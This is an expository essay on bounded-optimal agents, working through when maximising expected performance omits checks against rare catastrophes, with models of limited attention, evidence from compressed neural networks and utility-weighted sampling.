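# Average-case and worst-case standards for bounded-optimal agents facing rare catastrophes

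## What does bounded optimality require, and over what does it average?

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging artificial agents that have limited time and memory. An agent meets it if no other program its machine can run would do better on average over the situations the agent may face. The standard is a reply to perfect rationality, an older standard from economics and philosophy under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities). Finding that action takes computing time, so no real machine can meet the older standard outside trivial settings.

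An average weights the loss from a rare disaster by its probability. A program that uses computation to guard against the disaster may therefore score below one that doesn't, even if the disaster would be severe. Whether a bounded-optimal program would leave out such protection, and whether that would be a mistake, depends largely on what the definition averages over and who supplies the probabilities and losses.

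### Programs, machines and environments

The idea of bounded optimality spread among AI researchers in the mid-1980s, and Eric Horvitz was using the term by 1987. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defined it precisely. The paper first distinguishes the agent function from the agent program. The agent function describes what the agent does, assigning an action to every possible sequence of observations up to the present. The agent program is the code that produces this behaviour when a particular machine runs it.

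At each time step, the machine takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, carries out a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the action may be null, meaning that the agent does nothing. From the outside, a program that deliberates for ten steps looks like an agent that stands still for ten steps and then moves. The theory needs no separate penalty for thinking, because the delay is part of the agent's behaviour and its effects are already included in the result.

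An environment is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and what its actions lead to. Formally, it consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent can observe. In this version of the theory, environments are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same course of events. Russell and Subramanian note that they could extend the definitions to stochastic environments and that none of their results depends much on the restriction. Chance is represented instead by a probability distribution over which environment the agent is in. A hazard that strikes one run in a million is therefore represented as a separate environment with a probability of one in a million.

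The utility function assigns a single number to a history, the entire sequence of states that an environment passes through. The value of program l on machine M in environment E, written V(l, M, E), is the utility of the history that running the program produces. This value therefore reflects the quality of the agent's decisions, the time it took to reach them and any damage along the way.

Computation can then reduce utility overall, as a simple case shows. Suppose that each second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount, and that the designer can choose among several decision procedures that differ in running time and answer quality. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program consists of the single procedure whose answer quality, minus the utility lost while it runs, is highest. A slower procedure that gives better answers is a worse choice if the improvement is worth less than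 the utility lost to the extra delay.

### The definition

Let the designer have a set of environments and a probability p(E) for each. The bounded-optimal program for machine M is the program l, among all the programs that M can run, that maximises

Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E),

where the sum runs over every environment E in the set.

Perfect rationality maximises the same sum over all agent functions, including those that no program on M could produce in time. An extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the program that describes it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account.

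I. J. Good used the term type II rationality for optimising each deliberation separately, by finding the best combination of computation and action for every decision. This search itself takes computation and is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by having the designer, not the agent, choose one program for all the decisions the agent will ever face. Russell and Subramanian add that the two standards coincide if the designer is building an agent for one decision in one situation.

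They illustrate this with tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. A program that searched the game tree to its end would eventually find the right move, but it would run out of time long before then. Because 8 megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, the number of different programs that fit into the memory is very large but finite. At least one of them must therefore have the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters, and the computer can run it, although nobody knows which program it is.

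Russell (2017) described the idea in much the same way two decades later, in the interview *Defining Intelligence*. He said that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and that one of them, or a small class of equivalent ones, does best in the environments in question. He also held that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask for the configuration with which "on average, I'll do best".

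### One sum, and whose numbers go into it

"On average" is literal here. The worst environment is one term in the sum, weighted by its probability like every other. The sum has no separate term for the worst result, and no single result is bad enough to disqualify a program.

An example from Russell and Subramanian shows what this implies even without catastrophes. An agent has three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A deadline falls somewhere between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the agent must then use the best answer it has finished. Each possible deadline is a separate environment. One bounded-optimal program, they say, runs the first procedure and then the second. It has no answer in 20% of cases, an answer worth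 0.2 in 50% and one worth 0.5 in 30%, for an average of 0.25.

A program that runs only the second procedure has an answer worth 0.5 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages 0.25. The two programs are therefore equal under the definition, although this one leaves the agent with nothing two and a half times as often. (The third procedure, run alone, gives the best answers but averages only 0.21.) A designer who cares how often the agent has no answer has to express that in the utilities, for instance by giving that outcome a negative utility. Similarly, the designer may give a catastrophic history as large a negative utility as seems right, but the history adds only that utility times its probability to the sum.

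Maximising an average can still produce robust programs. Russell and Subramanian also simulated an automatic mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. The designer could build programs from 40 neural networks of increasing running time and accuracy. At the best speed of operation, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, and its performance hardly changed as arrival times became more irregular. Because the sequence ran a quick network first, the sorter already had an answer if the next letter arrived before a slower network finished. This robustness improved the average because irregular arrivals were common in the distribution.

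The most troublesome event for the mail sorter is a jam, which happens when a letter arrives before the program has dealt with the previous one. Jams cannot occur in the simulation, because a signal announces each arriving letter and the machine immediately acts on the best answer it has. Russell and Subramanian therefore never need to assign a jam a numerical value, and jams play no part in the optimisation. As a result, the example doesn't show how an average handles a rare and serious failure.

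The utility function and the probabilities in the sum belong to the designer. The utility function is external to the agent and defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some programs may represent these inputs explicitly, but the definition requires only that the program score highest when the designer computes the sum. A bounded-optimal program may therefore contain no estimate of how likely a hazard is, or no representation of the hazard at all.

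AIXI also differs from a bounded-optimal program in that its weights over environments are part of the agent. A bounded-optimal program is optimal for a machine, a set of environments, a distribution and a utility function that the designer chose, and changing any of these may make a different program optimal. If the designer's probability for a hazard is wrong, the program has no particular means of detecting the error, unless the computation needed to do so was already worth including given the wrong probability.

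### Worst-case and average-case versions

General theorems about strict bounded optimality are hard to prove because a trivial change to the machine can change which program is optimal. Computer scientists faced the same difficulty with algorithms and dealt with it by ignoring constant factors. They count a sorting method as optimal if no other method beats it by more than a fixed multiple on large inputs. Russell and Subramanian apply this idea to agents as asymptotic bounded optimality, which they define in two ways.

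The worst-case version needs a measure n of an environment's complexity (for example, the number of cities in a route-planning problem). A program's worst-case value at n is the lowest value it obtains in any environment of complexity n. A program l is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that, for all n above some threshold, l's worst-case value on a machine k times as fast is at least as high as that of any rival program on the original machine. This comparison doesn't weight environments by probability, so one that almost never occurs can set the minimum as easily as a common one.

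The average-case version puts the expected value back. A program l qualifies if there is a constant k such that l, on a machine k times as fast, has an expected value at least as high as that of any rival on the original machine. Here the distribution matters again, and complexity drops out of the definition. (In both versions k can stand for extra memory instead of extra speed.)

The factor k is the slack the designer allows. A program that qualifies is basically sound and would match the best program if its computer were k times faster. Russell and Subramanian would be content with any such program in a nontrivial setting unless k were enormous. They apply k to the machine rather than to the program's running time because these programs control their own running time and trade it against the quality of the answer, so "let it run k times longer" has no clear meaning.

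The three procedures from the deadline example illustrate the role of k. For a designer who doesn't know what kind of deadline to expect, Russell and Subramanian build a single program that runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds one after another. In this example, the best program for 1 second does nothing, those for 2 and 4 seconds both run the first procedure, and the one for 8 seconds runs the third. Running them all is wasteful on the original machine. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program has the answer worth 0.2 after half a second and the answer worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, so at every moment it does at least as well as the program that is optimal for the uniform deadline on the slower machine. Russell and Subramanian show that the construction works for a whole family of time pressures if the machine is faster by a small constant factor.

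For these results they use the worst-case definition, and they remark that almost identical results hold for the average-case one. That remark is only about theorems on time pressure. They note that in their simple model the quality of an answer depends only on how long the procedure runs, so worst-case and average-case behaviour are the same. The model includes nothing like a program that does well in almost every environment and terribly in one improbable one. Such a program can be rated highly on average and very poorly in the worst case.

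### Three programs and a rare hazard

A small example shows how the average-case and worst-case standards differ. Suppose a machine can run only three programs and faces one of two environments. The ordinary environment has probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, and the hazardous one has probability 10⁻⁶. The plain program does its task without looking for the hazard. The checking program looks for the hazard first, and the computation this takes lowers its utility by 0.01. If it finds the hazard, it brings the agent to a safe stop, which has utility 0 before the 0.01 is subtracted. The idle program does nothing in either environment.

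| Program | Utility in the ordinary environment | Utility in the hazardous environment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | −1,000 | 0.998999 |
| Checking | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.989999 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utilities follow directly from the definition:

- Plain: 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × (−1,000) = 0.999999 − 0.001 = 0.998999.
- Checking: 0.999999 × 0.99 + 0.000001 × (−0.01) = 0.98999901 − 0.00000001 = 0.989999.
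- Idle: 0 in both environments, hence 0.

Let p be the probability of the hazard, L the loss it causes an unprotected program, and c the utility lost by running the check that protects against it. In the example, p = 10⁻⁶, L = 1,000 and c = 0.01. Over a million runs, the check would use up about 10,000 units of utility and save about 1,000 on average. The plain program is therefore bounded-optimal by a margin of 0.009 per run, though other values could reverse the result.

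If the designer ranks the programs only by their lowest utility, the order reverses. The idle program comes first with 0, the checking program second with −0.01, and the plain program last with −1,000. The idle program's first place suggests a problem with worst-case standards.

If the check lowers utility only because it takes time, a machine ten times as fast reduces the loss from 0.01 to 0.001. The checking program then scores 0.999 in the ordinary environment and −0.001 in the hazardous one. Its expected utility is 0.998999, the same as the plain program's on the original machine. Both programs therefore meet the average-case asymptotic definition, the plain one with k = 1 and the checking one with k = 10. Strict bounded optimality on the original machine still rules out the checking program.

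## When does maximising expected performance drop protection against a rare hazard?

In the running example, the plain program beats the checking program by 0.009 per run. Writing both expected utilities in letters shows which values would reverse this. The plain program obtains 1 in the ordinary environment and −L in the hazardous one, while the checking program obtains 1 − c and −c:

- Plain: (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = (1 − p) − pL.
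- Checking: (1 − p) · (1 − c) + p · (−c) = (1 − p) − c.

The checking program's advantage is therefore pL − c. The bounded-optimal program includes the check if pL, the expected loss the check prevents, exceeds c, the utility its computation uses up.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.01, the break-even loss is c/p = 10,000. The example's loss of 1,000 is a tenth of that. At L = 100,000, the plain program's expected utility falls to 0.899999 and the checking program's is 0.989999, so maximising expected utility keeps the check. If L remains at 1,000, the check raises expected utility only if the hazard is more likely than one in 100,000 or the computation reduces utility by less than 0.001.

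L is measured from the utility of the safe stop, which is 0 here. Some agents have no harmless way to stop. If an emergency stop had a utility of −200, the check would reduce a loss of 1,000 to a loss of 200, so L would be 800.

Real checks also miss some hazards. Let r be the probability that the check finds the hazard when it is present. In deterministic environments, r is the probability-weighted share of hazardous environments in which the check works. The check then prevents an expected loss of prL, so maximising expected performance keeps the check if prL exceeds c. For a check that finds half of all hazards, prL equals c when L is 20,000.

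False alarms also reduce the value of the check, because each one stops the agent in an ordinary environment and loses a utility of 1. If they occur in a fraction f of ordinary runs, the check raises expected utility only if prL > c + (1 − p)f. A false-alarm rate of 1% adds almost 0.01 to the right-hand side, which roughly doubles the break-even loss, as missing half of all hazards would. At that rate there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real hazard.

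A check gains if it covers several hazards, because their pL terms add. Suppose that testing whether sensor readings are plausible would catch three different faults:

- one with p = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1,000, which contributes 0.001;
- one with p = 10⁻⁴ and L = 50, which contributes 0.005;
- one with p = 10⁻⁷ and L = 50,000, which contributes 0.005.

The total of 0.011 exceeds 0.01, so the shared check stays, although none of the three faults would justify it alone. Whether a program protects against a hazard can therefore depend on what else the same computation catches.

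Additional layers of protection are harder to justify. If L = 100,000, a check that finds 90% of hazards prevents an expected loss of 0.09, so the bounded-optimal program keeps it, leaving an expected loss of 0.01. A second check with the same overhead that catches 90% of the remaining hazards would prevent an expected loss of only 0.009, so the program omits it. Even a program with good protection leaves some risk in place, because the remaining expected loss eventually becomes too small to justify the overhead of another check.

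### Rare cases and high-stakes cases

The condition depends on p and L only through their product, so neither a hazard's rarity nor its high stakes alone determines whether maximising an average drops protection against it. The table applies the condition to five hazards, each with a perfect check that subtracts 0.01 from performance.

| Hazard | p | L | pL | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, slight loss | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Omitted |
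| Frequent, moderate loss | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Kept |
| Rare, large loss | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.001 | Omitted |
| Rare, very large loss | 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | 0.1 | Kept |
| Extremely rare, largest loss | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Omitted |

The bounded-optimal program ignores a fault that occurs in one run in ten, because the fault does little harm. It also ignores the hazard with the largest loss in the table. A loss of 100,000 once in a million runs justifies the same amount of computation as a loss of 1 once in ten runs, because both average 0.1 per run. Some people will find this hard to accept, but whether it is a mistake is a separate question from when the program omits protection.

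Rarity still matters in practice, because the loss L needed to justify a check grows as fast as the probability p shrinks. If a hazard is a thousand times less likely, the loss must be a thousand times larger to justify checking for it.

### Dividing a limited capacity

The check in the example is all or nothing, but much real preparation comes in degrees, and more thought about one situation leaves less for another. The economics paper *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), later published as *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), models this kind of choice. One of its motivating cases is the Fukushima nuclear accident. After the tsunami cut the power, the staff had to vent a reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity. The model is about people and institutions, but its central assumption, that an agent can process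 only a limited amount of information, applies equally to a machine.

Tomorrow the world will be in a rare regime with probability p_r or an ordinary one with probability p_n. Today the agent commits to a plan with one action for each regime, because it will have no time to think once it knows the regime. Each regime has a best action, a number the agent doesn't know exactly. Its belief about that number is a normal distribution with variance σ_r² in the rare regime and σ_n² in the ordinary one. An action that misses the best one by a distance d causes a loss of δd², where δ is the severity of mistakes in that regime. The agent minimises its expected loss by choosing its estimate of the best action, and that loss is then δ times the variance that remains after thinking.

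Thinking reduces the variance. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt measure it in bits and give the agent a total of κ bits to divide between the two regimes. If the rare regime receives κ_r bits, the remaining variance is

v_r = σ_r² · 2^(−2κ_r),

and similarly for v_n. Each bit cuts the variance to a quarter. The agent chooses κ_r and κ_n, which may add up to at most κ, to minimise the total expected loss p_r δ_r v_r + p_n δ_n v_n.

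Let W_r = p_r δ_r σ_r² and W_n = p_n δ_n σ_n². These are the probability-weighted losses the agent would expect in each regime without any thought at all. The best division gives the rare regime

κ_r = κ/2 + ¼ log₂(W_r / W_n)

bits, provided the result lies between 0 and κ. If the two weighted losses are equal, each regime gets half the capacity. If the rare regime becomes less likely, W_r falls and attention moves to the ordinary regime. Once the formula gives zero or less, the rare regime gets nothing. This happens when

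W_r ≤ W_n · 2^(−2κ).

The condition closely resembles the one for the check. The left side is the expected loss from facing the rare regime unprepared, which corresponds to pL. The right side is the weighted loss that would remain in the ordinary regime if it received all the capacity. This corresponds to c because it determines how much the agent gives up by taking the first bit of capacity away from ordinary work.

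When both regimes get some attention, the agent divides its capacity so that the weighted losses come out equal: p_r δ_r v_r = p_n δ_n v_n. The reason is that a small extra amount of capacity removes the same fraction of the loss in either regime. The same fraction of a larger weighted loss is worth more, so the agent gains by shifting capacity towards the regime with the larger one, and stops when the two are equal. Dividing both sides by the probabilities gives

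δ_r v_r / (δ_n v_n) = p_n / p_r.

If the rare regime is k times less likely than the ordinary regime, the expected loss in the rare regime is k times larger. This ratio does not depend on how harmful mistakes are or on the prior variances.

The table shows the result for a capacity of 5 bits, prior variances of 1 and a penalty of 1 for mistakes in the ordinary regime.

| Odds of the rare regime | Cost of mistakes in it (δ_r) | Bits it receives | Expected loss in it | Expected loss in the ordinary regime |
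|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 1.67 | 9.9 | 0.0099 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00098 |

In the first row, the agent is almost completely unprepared for the rare regime. If mistakes there become 100 times as harmful, the agent devotes a third of its capacity to that regime, and the remaining variance falls from 0.99 to 0.099. This preparation offsets only part of the increase in stakes. The expected loss in the rare regime still rises tenfold, to 9.9, though without any reallocation it would have risen to about 99. The loss in the ordinary regime also rises tenfold, so the ratio between the two stays at 1,000.

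In the last row the rare regime gets no attention. With these values the threshold is at odds of 1 to 1,024, and each additional bit of capacity divides those odds by four. At odds of one to a million, a machine with 5 bits would ignore the rare regime unless mistakes there were at least 977 times as bad as ordinary ones. A machine with 10 bits would give it a little attention even if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. The effect is the same as in the running example, where a faster machine needed less time for the check, except that here attention can be divided.

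Preparation for ordinary times can also help in the rare regime, if the two call for similar actions. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that it helps little unless the best actions in the two regimes are strongly correlated. The reduction in variance grows with the square of the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5, even very precise knowledge of the ordinary regime removes only about a quarter of the variance of the best action in the rare regime. In the first version of their paper, they apply this to Fukushima, arguing that knowing how to run a plant efficiently on a normal day is little use when a tsunami has disabled its cooling system.

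Agents prepare even less under two further extensions. If each agent's best action depends partly on what others do, each has less reason to think about the rare regime when the others neglect it. With 5 bits and half of an agent's best action determined by the average action of the others, agents stop thinking about the rare regime at odds of about 1 to 257 instead of 1 to 1,024. If agents also have to learn the probability of the rare regime from experience, quiet periods lower their estimate. In one of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's examples, agents start with a correct estimate of 1%. Under the updating rule in that example, a hundred periods without the event halve the estimate to 0.5%, so agents prepare less.

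In a related model from *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022), agents also ignore sufficiently unlikely events. Sundaresan accepts that high stakes could draw attention to an unlikely event, but says that at some point the unlikeliness outweighs the stakes, as with meteors, which people don't normally worry about. The condition pL > c supports this claim only if losses have an upper limit or grow more slowly than probabilities shrink.

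In Sundaresan's model, preparing for a state takes the same effort however likely the state is. In standard models of limited attention, the effort needed to learn about a state is proportional to its probability. The probability multiplies both the effort and the benefit, so it cancels, and agents end up equally uncertain in all states. Similarly, a program that incurred the penalty c for its check only when the hazard was present would have an expected penalty of pc, and it would keep the check whenever L exceeded c. The omission in the running example therefore depends on the program incurring the penalty in every run. Whether a program can instead concentrate its computation where the stakes are high is a separate question.

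### Capped losses

So far the agent has borne the whole loss, but the owners of a bankrupt company often don't, because they lose at most what they invested. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt add this limited liability to their model by setting a minimum payoff. They show that the agent then prepares even less for the rare regime, although the minimum is the same in both regimes.

A cap on losses weakens the incentive to prepare for the rare regime more than the incentive to prepare for the ordinary one, because the agent has thought less about the rare regime. Its action there tends to miss by more, so its loss reaches the cap more often. Beyond the cap, a worse mistake adds nothing to the loss, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding it. The proof assumes that mistakes are equally harmful in both regimes, that prior uncertainty about the rare regime is at least as great as about the ordinary one,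 and that the cap is not too tight.

With 5 bits again, costs and prior variances of 1, and odds of 1 to 100, the rare regime receives 0.84 bits when losses are uncapped, and its remaining variance is 0.31. If the agent can lose at most 1 in either regime, its best division gives the rare regime only 0.56 bits, and the variance rises to 0.46. Expected loss in the rare regime is then about 50% higher for anyone who bears it in full. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would want agents to think more about rare events than they do under limited liability.

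A cap on losses can also remove the check in the running example. Suppose that the hazard causes a loss of 100,000, but the company that designs the agent can lose no more than 5,000 and enters that figure as L. Then pL is 0.005, which is less than the 0.01 lost by running the check, so the program that is bounded-optimal for the company's utility function omits it. This gains 0.005 per run by the company's figures but loses 0.09 by the true ones. A designer who limits the range of the utility scale for technical reasons produces the same result unintentionally. If no loss can exceed 5,000, a check that lowers utility by 0.01 is not worth running against a hazard with a probability below two in a million, however much harm the hazard does.

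### Evidence from compressed neural networks

Nobody can find the bounded-optimal program for a realistic machine, so there is no direct evidence of what such programs leave out. Compressed neural networks provide an indirect test. Compression reduces the memory or computation that a trained network needs. Pruning does this by setting some of the network's weights to zero, and quantization by storing each weight with fewer bits. If limited capacity goes to whatever raises average performance most, compression should reduce performance on rare cases first.

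The comparison is loose, because compression methods don't search for the best small network. Studies of compression also normally count every wrong answer as equally bad, so they compare common and rare examples (different values of p) while L stays the same. They therefore can't show how a network would treat a rare case with an enormous loss.

The best-known early result comes from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of compression and compared accuracy class by class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 72.60%, but in 637 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the others, but the losses were much more concentrated than the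 gains. Quantization to 8-bit whole numbers significantly affected only 119 classes.

Hooker and colleagues also looked at the individual images on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed. They described these as belonging to the long tail of infrequent cases, but many were difficult for other reasons. In a sample inspected by 85 volunteers, 20% of these images were judged to have a wrong or inadequate label and 44% to require a distinction between very similar classes, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. So some of the damage fell on images with no clear right answer. The class-level figures are also quite noisy. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) split the 50 ImageNet test images in each class into halves and compared the drops in accuracy after pruning. The correlation between halves was 0.70 with 90% of the weights removed and 0.49 with 70% removed. Hooker and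 colleagues repeated the training 30 times, but that doesn't make up for having so few test images.

A more direct test of rarity needs classes of very different sizes. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used two medical datasets of this kind. In the chest X-ray dataset, the most frequent label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. They tested 960 configurations, covering two network designs, four pruning methods and pruning levels up to 95%, and did not give rare classes extra weight during training. With every method, it generally took less pruning for rarer conditions to lose a fifth of their score, and they had lost more by the highest pruning level, although individual conditions departed from this pattern. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the networks represent common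 diseases redundantly but rely on a few weights to recognise a rare disease, which pruning can easily remove.

This fits the prediction well for older image networks. It also shows that the rarest class isn't always the most serious one to miss. In the second dataset, which contains photographs of skin lesions, the rarest class is dermatofibroma, a benign growth, and missing it is much less serious than missing a melanoma.

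Some of the uneven damage is due to bad engineering. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions into internet-connected devices, and found that most of the damage to particular classes came from a pruning recipe that treats each layer separately. A different recipe could remove that damage. A smaller part was intrinsic to the loss of capacity. Only that part resembles what a bounded-optimal program leaves out, since such a program by definition couldn't restore the protection without lowering its average performance.

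Results for language models conflict. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models and found that broad academic knowledge mostly survived better than obscure knowledge about particular characters and public figures. The difference was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite with three models and 11 compression methods. It sorted one test's questions by the popularity of their subjects and measured the share of its original accuracy that each group kept. Under pruning that retains a fixed number of weights in every small block, questions about obscure subjects kept a share 22.7 to 39.5 percentage points above the overall figure, while questions about popular subjects fell 3.6 to 14.4 points below it. The pattern was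 less consistent on a second test.

Wu and colleagues' comparison isolates rarity better, because Ning and colleagues compared two tests that also differ in subject and style. But Wu and colleagues measured relative losses, and the uncompressed models were already about 30 percentage points less accurate on obscure subjects. Accuracy stayed higher on popular subjects until compression ruined the model. One possible explanation is that training had already left out most of the obscure facts, so compression had few left to remove.

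Factors other than rarity also predict damage in these models. In *UniComp* (2026), one pruned model kept 83.66% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40.15% on reasoning, even though many tasks require reasoning. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that when quantized models had to retrieve information from very long texts, accuracy fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English. This fits the prediction if those languages were rarer in the training data.

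*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) uses a small mathematical example to show how optimising an average can increase error on inputs outside the sample. Engineers often choose quantized weights by minimising the average error on calibration data. The example compares two candidate sets of weights for a single layer with two inputs, and both sets have tiny errors on the calibration data. The set with the smaller average error makes a larger error on a new input, while the other set makes none. If the calibration data contain no instance of a hazard, the optimisation in effect sets the hazard's probability p to zero, so the expected loss pL is zero for any finite loss L.

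## Can a program direct its computation to where the stakes are high?

In the running example, the check lowers utility by 0.01 in every run, although only one run in a million contains the hazard. If a program could concentrate its computation on the few outcomes or situations where a mistake would be disastrous, it might get the same protection with much less, and c could fall below pL.

An agent that decides by imagining what might happen can imagine only a few possibilities. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, argue that such an agent should favour possibilities with extreme utilities over those that are merely likely. They write about human decisions, but the argument applies to any agent that estimates expected utility from a limited number of simulations.

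### Sampling a one-in-a-million disaster

The obvious method, which Lieder and colleagues call representative sampling, is to simulate outcomes in proportion to their probability and average their utilities. The average is correct over many samples, but a small sample almost never contains a rare outcome.

Their example is a choice such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Disaster has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a utility of −10⁹, and every other outcome has a utility between −1 and 1. The expected utility is about −1,000, so the agent should decline. But an agent that simulates n outcomes will miss the disaster with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which doesn't fall to one half until n is about 693,000. Even an agent with time for 10,000 simulations would miss the disaster 99% of the time and accept the risk.

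Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, avoids this by drawing outcomes from a different distribution q(o) and weighting each one by w = p(o)/q(o), where p(o) is the outcome's real probability. If the agent draws an outcome a thousand times too often, each draw therefore counts a thousandth as much. The estimate is the weighted average Σ w · u(o) / Σ w, where u(o) is the outcome's utility compared with not taking the action.

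The best q is the one that makes the estimate most accurate. With s samples and a true expected utility of E, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(1/s) · Σ p(o)² · (u(o) − E)² / q(o).

The values of q must add up to 1, so sampling one outcome more often means sampling others less. The variance is lowest when shifting a little probability between outcomes no longer reduces it. This happens when p(o) · |u(o) − E| / q(o) is the same for every outcome, which gives the rule

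q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o) − E|.

An outcome exactly as good as the average gets no samples, because it adds nothing to the variance. For the disaster, suppose that all other outcomes have a utility of 0, so that E = −1,000:

- Disaster: 10⁻⁶ × |−10⁹ + 1,000| = 999.999.
- Everything else: 0.999999 × |0 + 1,000| = 999.999.

The disaster therefore makes up half the samples on average, and ten samples have a 99.9% chance of including it at least once. The even split doesn't depend on these numbers, because probability-weighted distances above and below an average always balance. An outcome that is alone on its side of the average gets half the samples, however rare it is.

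The agent can't apply this rule directly, because the rule contains E, the quantity the agent is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues replace E with the average result of similar past decisions, or with 0 if there is no such information. They call the result utility-weighted sampling. With 0 in place of E, the disaster has a weight of 1,000 and all other outcomes together have at most 1, so almost every sample is the disaster. (Lieder and colleagues put its share at 99.85% or more.)

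An estimate from one such sample is −10⁹, a million times the true expected loss, but it has the right sign, which is enough to decide correctly. The derivation is also less well justified with few samples. Lieder and colleagues minimise variance because bias matters less as samples accumulate, but they apply the rule to agents that draw only a few.

### A better estimate under the same criterion

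Sampling the hazard more often may seem to favour keeping the check. In the running example it doesn't. Going without the check gains 0.01 in the ordinary environment and loses 999.99 in the hazardous one, for an expected gain of 0.009. The optimal rule gives each environment half the samples. Suppose the agent draws each of them once. The weights are 0.999999/0.5 = 1.999998 and 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, and the estimate is

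(1.999998 × 0.01 − 0.000002 × 999.99) / 2 = 0.009.

The agent has spent half its simulations on the hazard but still correctly omits the check, because the corrective weights restore the hazard's real probability in the result.

For a choice between two actions, Lieder and colleagues derive an even simpler procedure. The agent samples events in proportion to their probability times the difference in utility between the actions, then picks the action that was better in more of the samples. In the running example, the hazard has a weight of p(L − c) and the ordinary environment has a weight of (1 − p)c. The hazard's weight is larger exactly when pL > c, so with enough samples this procedure reproduces the condition for keeping a check.

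With L = 1,000, the hazard makes up 9% of the samples, and three samples give the wrong majority only about 2% of the time. With L = 100,000, it makes up 91%, and the agent usually keeps the check. Representative sampling would nearly always omit the check in both cases. Omitting it is correct in the first case but loses 0.09 per run in the second. Utility-weighted sampling helps an agent that would otherwise overlook an important hazard because it runs too few simulations, but it doesn't add protection where maximising expected utility would omit the check.

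### Tests on people

If people sample in this way, extreme events should come to mind too easily and seem too frequent. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found a rank correlation of 0.46 between extremity and overestimation across 37 events. Participants overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and underestimated the number of people who moved home by 52%. However, the more extreme events were mostly rarer too, and people tend to overestimate small frequencies anyway.

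Experiments by Madan and colleagues (2014) separate the two explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between a door that always gave 20 points and one that gave 40 or 0 with equal probability, or between two similar doors with losses. They judged the extreme result more frequent than the moderate one, although the two were equally frequent. They took the risky door in 45% of choices between gains and 35% of choices between losses. After Lieder and colleagues fitted its two parameters to these choices, utility-weighted sampling gave 54% and 36%.

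A stricter test used 60 new choices between described gambles, with the model's parameters fitted to other problems. The model predicted the more popular option in 87% of them, compared with 93% for cumulative prospect theory, the best-known descriptive theory of risky choice. It was more accurate than prospect theory at predicting the proportion of people who would choose each option, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.084, though the best existing models achieved about 0.012.

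These results support the idea that how extreme an outcome is affects whether people think of it, but they are weaker evidence that people use their limited capacity well. The fitted number of samples ranged from 1 to 10 across datasets. Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that simulating outcomes may take people so little effort that a rational agent would draw many more samples and show much less bias.

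For rare catastrophes, what people learn from experience matters more than how they judge gambles described to them. Ludvig and Spetch (2011, *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*) summarise earlier research as showing that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*) note that earlier experiments on learning from experience had studied rarity and extremity only separately. The door experiments therefore can't show which tendency is stronger when an outcome is both rare and extreme.

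### What the program needs to know already

To sample outcomes by their importance, a program must know which ones are extreme before it simulates them. If it had to evaluate every outcome first, it could add up the results and would not need samples. Lieder and colleagues concede a version of this problem. Comparing two actions across all pairs of outcomes takes too much computation when there are many outcomes, so their model of described gambles applies only to choices with few outcomes.

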